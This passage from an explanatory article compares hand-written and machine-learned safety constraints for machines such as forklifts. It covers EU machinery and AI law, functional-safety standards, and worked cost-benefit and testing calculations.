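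A proof can replace the filter trials. In the ideal case, it reduces P(C|E) to zero, so the controller's error rate no longer matters. Hess and colleagues point out that this requires accurate sensors and complete knowledge of the harmful states and possible disturbances. If the proof assumes a dry floor but 2% of critical events happen on a wet one, the filter could fail in up to 2% of them. A controller that makes one error in 10 hours would then cause a severe injury every 500,000 hours, 20 times the permitted rate.

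### Why learned functions are harder to certify

Written specifications are always incomplete in an open environment, such as a public road, where nobody can list every situation in advance. Under ISO 21448, engineers must keep refining the specification as they discover new dangers, but this takes a long time and does not guarantee that they will find them all. The designers of TCAS, for example, added the missing rule about reversals only after the Überlingen collision.

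A learned function has to work in the same open environment. It may handle a situation that nobody listed if the situation resembles its training data. But Hess and colleagues describe difficulties that written functions have to a lesser degree or not at all. Examples from the edge of the operating conditions are rare and expensive, so the training data usually lack some of the cases that matter most for safety. The world also changes after training. For example, a warehouse might introduce uniforms that are missing from its person detector's training data. And people often cannot follow how a neural network reaches its decisions.

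Learned functions are difficult to verify because much of what they do is encoded in training data instead of a specification. An assessor can check a written braking rule against its specification. For a network trained on labelled images, the closest thing to a specification may be the images, so the assessor has to judge whether they represent everything the machine will encounter.

A safety filter solves some of these problems for a learned controller. If changes in the warehouse make the controller propose dangerous actions, the filter can block them without detecting what changed. But the filter's assumptions can go out of date too, for instance when the brakes wear. Hess and colleagues also assume that the harmful states are known exactly. A filter that learned from images what counts as a spill doesn't meet this assumption, so their argument doesn't cover it.

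It is also unclear how much work a filter saves. Hess and colleagues expect it to reduce testing but acknowledge that proving a safe region valid can take as much effort as validating the controller.

### What the technical standards ask for

IEC 61508 is the most general functional safety standard, and many industries have built their own standards on it. Engineers who follow it write detailed specifications. It also recommends formal methods (mathematical specification and proof), particularly for functions with a high safety integrity level, the standard's measure of how reliable a function must be.

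Two documents from 2024 deal with AI specifically. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than binding requirements. It describes a design in which a monitor checks whether a learned component is still operating under the conditions its developers assumed, and a backup system takes over if it isn't. ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles, is stricter. According to Hess and colleagues, it requires supervisory logic that keeps the AI component within predefined limits, possibly with a non-AI backup.

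A manufacturer that learns a function may therefore also have to design a limit around it. Whether learning still saves work depends on how simple that limit can be. For a forklift, a low speed limit in areas where people walk is easy to write, unlike a rule for recognising people in camera images. The learned function also still needs testing, and Hess and colleagues expect learned functions to increase the testing effort.

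### The EU Machinery Regulation

European Union law also treats some learned safety functions differently from hand-written ones. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines such as factory robots and forklifts, but generally not cars or aircraft, which have their own rules.

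Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The exceptions include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For these, manufacturers must always involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised to assess products. If such a system is built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system.

| Safety function | Who assesses it |
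|---|---|
| Person detector or logic unit without self-evolving behaviour, built to harmonised standards that cover all requirements | the manufacturer alone, if it wishes |
| The same device, not built to such standards | a notified body is involved |
| Self-evolving function that uses machine learning | a notified body is always involved |

A harmonised standard is one that the EU has recognised as a way to meet the law's requirements. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that require outside assessment, including learned safety components, vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools.

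Under the regulation, a category with a serious potential risk belongs on this list if, for example, it lacks harmonised standards or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both conditions probably apply to learned functions, so their listing doesn't necessarily mean that they cause more accidents. The European Commission can move a category to the less strict list, so the requirements for learned functions could ease once good standards exist.

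The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) argues that the term covers any function produced by machine learning, even one that stops changing before the machine goes on sale. But the regulation mentions a machine's "learning phase" and the "intended evolution" of its behaviour over its lifetime, which suggests that the term was meant for machines that keep learning in use. Many learned constraints are fixed after training, so they would count as self-evolving only under the broader reading. Until the question is settled, a cautious manufacturer would plan for an outside assessment.

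The regulation also limits what a machine may learn in use. The manufacturer of every machine must set the limits of its safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The manufacturer must also make it possible to log new versions of safety software for five years after each upload.

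Self-evolving machines designed for some degree of autonomy have to meet further requirements:

- They must stay within their defined task and movement space.
- They must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which are kept for one year.
- People must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe.

The fixed task and movement space works like the written outer limit in a layered design. The rules also make it harder to handle changing conditions by retraining. A manufacturer that updates a learned constraint every month has to log and test twelve versions a year, and may have to go back to the notified body for some of them.

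### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was also due to apply its high-risk requirements directly to machinery. These include requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, removed this overlap. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip, a French workplace-risk organisation, concludes that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

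The change did not postpone the Machinery Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists the changes up to July 2026, and none of them affects the start date set in 2023 or the rule on notified bodies for learned functions. A further proposal, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), concerns digitalisation and common specifications, which are technical requirements the Commission can write when harmonised standards are missing.

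Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the July law leaves workers' protections unsettled until 2028. In their example, a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a person, and neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out why because no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this concern by requiring some learned systems to record their safety decisions from January 2027. But the records serve only to show national authorities, on request, that the machine complies with the law, and the regulation gives the driver no right to see them.

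Other products follow different timetables. The European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect.

| Product | Rules for a learned safety component | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation, with a notified body if the component is self-evolving | 20 January 2027 |
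| Machinery | additional AI requirements | by 2 August 2028 |
| Lifts and medical devices | AI Act's high-risk requirements, if the component is classed as high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Civil aircraft | aviation rules that take the AI Act's requirements into account | no single date |

For aviation, the European Union's law places the duty on the Commission instead of manufacturers. The Commission must consider the high-risk requirements when it writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. Aviation regulators still determine the technical content, and they already have procedures for certifying systems such as TCAS and ACAS X.

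The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to a product type that was on the market before the Act's start date, unless its design changes significantly. If retraining counts as a significant change, manufacturers will have a reason to keep an old model even when retraining it on newer data would make it safer.

The July law also redefined a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Union's explanatory text excludes systems that serve only purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation.

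This could favour designs that pair a learned controller with a written filter, because the filter, which has the safety purpose, may not count as AI, and the controller, which is AI, is meant to do the job efficiently. The exemption is uncertain, though, because a controller's failure can still endanger people if the filter has gaps. The AI Act also does not draw its line exactly between written and learned functions. Its new list of AI technologies includes expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation, so some written or computed constraints may fall under the Act too.

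### Does it help to be able to read a rule?

The main argument for stricter treatment of learned functions is that people can inspect written ones. An assessor who reads the braking rule will find the assumed deceleration and can ask whether it holds on a wet road. Nobody can find such an assumption by reading the weights of a neural network. When a written rule fails, engineers can often identify the faulty part and correct it, as they did after the Überlingen collision. They also have a longer record of faults for written rules than for learned functions.

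But a readable rule can still be wrong. The dry-road deceleration looks just as reasonable in a specification for wet roads, and only measurements can show that it is wrong there. Long written rules, such as those of TCAS, can also be almost as hard to understand as a neural network. ACAS X's computed table is far too large to read, but checking it against proven formulas revealed errors that no reader would have noticed.

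Some learned constraints are also easy to read, such as the tokamak density limit and the motorway driving rules. If "self-evolving" covers every function produced by machine learning, a one-line formula fitted to data would need the same outside assessment as a neural network with millions of weights. A manufacturer that followed the right standards could still assess hundreds of pages of written logic itself.

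It would make more sense to base scrutiny on how well people can understand and test a function than on whether a program learned it. "Machine learning" is a rough proxy for that, though it is easier to apply in law. The European Union's Machinery Regulation does not treat compliance as a guarantee of safety. It allows for shortcomings in the harmonised standards, and authorities can order a manufacturer to fix or withdraw a machine that meets every requirement but still puts people at risk.

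## How can the two options be compared in one calculation?

A written and a learned constraint differ in what they cost in engineers' time, test data, assessors' fees, lost output and accidents. A designer who puts a price on each of these can add them up for both options and choose the cheaper one:

total cost = design + data + certification + years of use × (lost output + expected harm)

Lost output is the yearly cost of false unsafe errors. Expected harm is the yearly cost of false safe errors:

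expected harm = demands per year × probability of failure per demand × cost of a failure

A demand is an occasion on which the constraint has to prevent a failure.

Industry has used similar sums for decades. Torres Echeverria reviews several in a thesis on safety systems for oil, gas and chemical plants. One early Norwegian model added up the costs of purchase, upkeep and production lost to false alarms, but left out accidents. Torres Echeverria considers this a significant omission because the model cannot account for the benefit of reducing risk. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) measures the danger that remains with a monitor in place separately from the loss of performance. These two measures correspond to the last two terms of the sum.

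### How each cost changes with more data

| Cost | Written constraint | Learned constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Design | high, whatever the number of samples | often lower, since nobody has to write the boundary |
| Data | a few measurements, such as a car's deceleration | price per sample × number of samples |
| Certification | a review of the rule and tests of its assumptions | many new tests, and more after each retraining |
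| Lost output | constant until someone revises the rule | falls quickly at first, then slowly |
| Expected harm | constant until someone revises the rule | falls if the data cover dangerous situations, but rarely to zero |

More training samples reduce the learned constraint's errors. More test samples let engineers rule out lower failure rates and may stop them from adopting a bad constraint, but they don't change the constraint itself.

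The returns from training data usually diminish. Suppose quadrupling the number of samples halves the false unsafe errors, and these errors cost $80,000 a year with 1,000 samples. The next 3,000 samples save $40,000 a year, but the 12,000 after that save only $20,000.

*Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a start-up that pays $1 per image and loses $1 million in profit if its object detector misses a performance target. If the start-up can buy images only once, it should keep adding to the order until the chance that one more image would make the difference between missing and meeting the target falls to one in a million, which is the price of an image divided by the penalty. That chance is difficult to estimate because a small error in the predicted learning curve can lead to buying far too much or far too little. In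 the paper's experiments, planning with a range of predictions instead of a single one roughly halved the risk of missing the target.

### A break-even example

The figures in this example are invented. A factory runs a machine under a cautious written constraint. A learned constraint would recover $100,000 a year of lost output. The machine faces 1,000 demands a year, and a failure costs $10 million. Suppose for now that the written constraint never fails and that the learned one has passed N tests without a failure.

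By the zero-failure rule, the 95% upper bound on the learned constraint's failure probability is about 3/N, so the bound on yearly harm is

1,000 × 3/N × $10 million = $30 billion/N

After 3,000 tests, the bound is still $10 million a year, a hundred times the gain. Reducing it to $100,000 a year takes 300,000 tests, so the comparison depends heavily on the price of a test.

| Price per test | Cost of 300,000 tests | Years of recovered output needed to pay for them |
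|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3 million | 30 |
| $1 | $300,000 | 3 |
| 1 cent | $3,000 | 0.03 (11 days) |

At 300,000 tests, the possible harm still cancels the whole gain, so the factory needs more tests to come out ahead. Over T years at c dollars per test, the cost of the tests plus the bound on harm is lowest at

N = √($30 billion × T/c)

Over ten years, if each test costs one cent, the best number of tests is about 5.5 million. They cost $55,000 and leave at most $55,000 of expected harm, while the learned constraint recovers $1 million of output. If each test costs $10, the best number is about 173,000, but the tests and the maximum expected harm add up to $3.5 million, so the factory should keep the written constraint. The learned constraint pays only if a test costs less than about 83 cents.

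This limit rises with the number of machines. With 100 identical machines in the same conditions, the recovered output and the possible harm are both 100 times as large, but the factory still needs to test the constraint only once. It can then afford up to $83 per test.

Tests that cost one cent are almost certainly simulations. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that an estimate of the remaining risk must include the uncertainty that simulated data add. Suppose the simulator leaves out a situation that arises in 1 of 100,000 demands, and the learned constraint always fails in it. These failures alone cause $100,000 of expected harm a year, which cancels the gain, and no number of tests in that simulator would detect them.

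### The written constraint can fail too

Treating the written constraint as perfect gives it an unfair advantage. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how to allow for the chance that a safety claim is wrong. Suppose engineers believe with probability p that a system's failure probability per demand is at most q_L, and that it is at most q_H if they are mistaken. Then

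expected failure probability ≤ p·q_L + (1 − p)·q_H

In their example, p is 99%, q_L is one in a billion and q_H is one in 1,000. The result is about 1 in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Proving an even lower q_L would therefore barely lower the result. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety assessments turned out to be badly wrong.

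If the factory's written constraint fails once in 100,000 demands, it causes $100,000 in expected harm a year. Replacing it removes that harm, so the learned constraint can cause up to $200,000 in expected harm a year before the factory is worse off.

| Failure probability of the written constraint | Its expected harm per year | Tests the learned constraint needs to break even | Cost at $10 a test |
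|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 300,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | 150,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | 27,000 | $270,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | 3,000 | $30,000 |

A learned constraint can therefore easily beat a poor written one. But a fair comparison must also allow for doubt about the learned constraint, because its tests may have missed something important, such as winter conditions. If engineers give that possibility the same 1% probability and the same worst case, the two doubts cancel out and the factory needs about 297,000 tests, almost as many as at the start. The written constraint's residual risk favours learning only if engineers have more reason to doubt that constraint than the tests.

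### When to stop buying data

The break-even calculation assumes that the learned constraint will pass its tests. Before paying for them, the factory has to consider that it might not. Decision theory has a measure for this, the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is the average improvement in a decision from seeing a particular set of data first. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain it for public health, where the options are policies. In general form,

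EVSI = E_X[ max over a of E(NB_a | X) ] − max over a of E(NB_a)

Here a is an option, NB_a is its net benefit in money, X is the data not yet collected, and E is an average over everything uncertain. The first term is the expected net benefit of choosing after seeing the data, and the second is the expected net benefit of choosing now. Subtracting the price of the data from the EVSI gives the expected net benefit of sampling, and the best sample size maximizes this.

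Suppose the factory's engineers think it 80% likely that the learned constraint never fails and 20% likely that it fails once in 10,000 demands. They compare it over ten years with a perfect written constraint, whose net benefit they set at zero. A sound learned constraint gains $1 million. A flawed one recovers the same output but causes $10 million of harm on average, for a net loss of $9 million. The expected benefit of adopting the learned constraint now is therefore 0.8 × $1 million − 0.2 × $9 million = −$1 million, so without more data the factory keeps the written one.

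A flawed constraint passes N tests with a probability of about e^(−N/10,000). If the factory adopts the learned constraint only after N tests without a failure, its expected benefit is

$800,000 − $1.8 million × e^(−N/10,000)

The EVSI equals this amount, or zero if the amount is negative.

| Tests | EVSI | Cost at $10 a test | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $0 | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
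| 10,000 | $138,000 | $100,000 | $38,000 |
| 20,000 | $556,000 | $200,000 | $356,000 |
| 30,000 | $710,000 | $300,000 | $410,000 |
| 40,000 | $767,000 | $400,000 | $367,000 |
| 50,000 | $788,000 | $500,000 | $288,000 |

The factory should plan for about 28,900 tests, the point at which one more test adds only $10 of expected benefit, and stop earlier if a test fails. If each test cost one cent, it should plan for about 98,000.

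A programme of 5,000 tests has no value because it cannot change the decision. With fewer than about 8,100 tests, even a perfect record would leave too much risk for the factory to drop the written constraint. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) derives the general rule that a test has no value if no result would change the decision. It also notes that several tests can be valuable together even if none is worth its price alone, so a factory that considered one test at a time would never start testing.

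A quicker calculation gives an upper limit on spending. If someone could tell the factory for certain whether the constraint was flawed, the expected benefit would be 0.8 × $1 million = $800,000. No test programme can be worth more than this, which rules out spending $3 million on 300,000 tests at $10 each. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies the same limit during data collection, where stopping is certainly right once perfect information would be worth less than the next observation costs.

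The result depends heavily on how often a flawed constraint would fail. If it fails once in 50,000 demands instead of once in 10,000, it loses only $1 million over ten years, and adopting the learned constraint now has an expected benefit of $600,000. The first test would add about $4 to that benefit but cost $10, so the calculation favours adopting the constraint without testing it, which an assessor would be unlikely to accept.

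Choosing between options often takes less data than measuring performance precisely. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, planned a test of a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Meeting all their precision targets would take 1,181 patients, or 522 without the strictest one. The extra 659 patients would raise the study's expected gain by only 8.8%, so they recommended 522.

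### Starting cautiously and learning from operation

The factory can also decide in stages. It can start with the conservative written constraint in control and run the learned one alongside it, only recording what it would have done. If the records look good, engineers can let the learned constraint gradually relax the limits. Developers of automated cars do something similar. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, one participant described staged releases with mileage targets, and another found it hard to say how much road data is enough.

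Staging helps because running a few machines for a short time requires less evidence than running many for decades. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this to airliners. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights before certification, while an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime. The tests need only support confidence in the first six months of flights by a small fleet, and those six months then provide evidence for the next six.

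Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much operation each stage can include. They start from the probability that the system has no dangerous fault and assume the worst case for how often it fails if it has one. The table shows how much further operation their calculation supports after a period without accidents, with 95% confidence that no accident will occur.

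| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. In one example, five driverless vehicles work on an enclosed site for two years, and then ten more start each month. The period covered by the 95% confidence drops to 10 months when the expansion begins. Adding only three vehicles a month in the first year of expansion keeps that period at 15.4 months or more.

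The required confidence should depend on the cost of a failure. With a prior probability of 92%, one year without a failure gives the factory 95% confidence that the next five years will also pass without one. The remaining 5% chance of a $10 million failure is an expected loss of $500,000, which equals the value of the output that the learned constraint would recover in those five years. The factory would therefore need more than 95% confidence to gain from using the learned constraint.

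Operating logs are useful only if they distinguish false safe errors from false unsafe ones. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) use an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, with two errors of each kind. If each decision were a demand and errors cost the same as at the factory, the estimated harm from the two false safe errors would be $400,000 a year. If the log recorded only the total of four errors, the estimate could be anywhere from zero to $800,000. Salako and Muhammad show that even attempts to interpret such logs cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

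Logs also do not record what would have happened without an intervention. If a monitor brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct that missing outcome to judge whether braking was necessary. For the same reason, a log kept under a conservative constraint contains little direct evidence about the states the constraint forbids. The factory can collect that evidence only by relaxing the limits in small steps or by testing elsewhere.

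Old logs are less useful when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with 200 driving scenarios completed without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in safety from 84.4% to only about 89.9%, and more old data add almost nothing.

### Objections to the calculation

Many people object to putting a price on harm to people. Torres Echeverria calls including accident costs controversial and difficult. Such a sum also ignores who gains and who is harmed, for example when a factory's owner gains and its workers are harmed. But health services do put a price on health. Jackson and colleagues note that the body that advises Britain's health service on new treatments accepts costs of about £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of healthy life.

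Designers can also limit the role of the price by ruling out every option that breaks a legal minimum or exceeds a fixed risk, and comparing costs only among the rest. Under the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an operator has to keep reducing risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the break-even example, counting harm at three times its price would triple the number of tests to 900,000. Designers can instead keep the quantities separate. Torres Echeverria and *Multi-objective optimization of safety instrumented systems maintenance strategy* (2021) both look for designs that do well on dangerous failures, false alarms and cost, and a person then chooses among them.

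The worst outcomes are also the hardest to estimate. If 1 in 100 of the factory's failures cost $1 billion instead of $10 million, the average cost of a failure would roughly double, and so would the number of tests needed to break even. The factory is unlikely to have any data on such failures. But a designer can often work out the failure cost at which the decision changes, without knowing the actual cost. With one machine, ten years of use and $10 tests, the learned constraint pays only if a failure costs less than about $830,000, so a designer who is sure that a failure would cost more can reject the learned constraint without estimating the worst case.

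One objection to the break-even example is that it compares a pessimistic figure for harm, the 95% upper bound, with an ordinary estimate of the gain. If every failure probability was equally likely before the tests, the expected probability of failure after N successes is about 1/N, a third of the bound, and the factory breaks even at 100,000 tests. Bishop and colleagues call predicting accidents from the bound alone needlessly pessimistic, because it ignores the chance that the system has no dangerous fault. However, an expected value depends on the prior, and few engineers could justify treating all failure probabilities as equally likely. Bishop and colleagues therefore use the least favourable prior, as Zhao and colleagues did for test miles.
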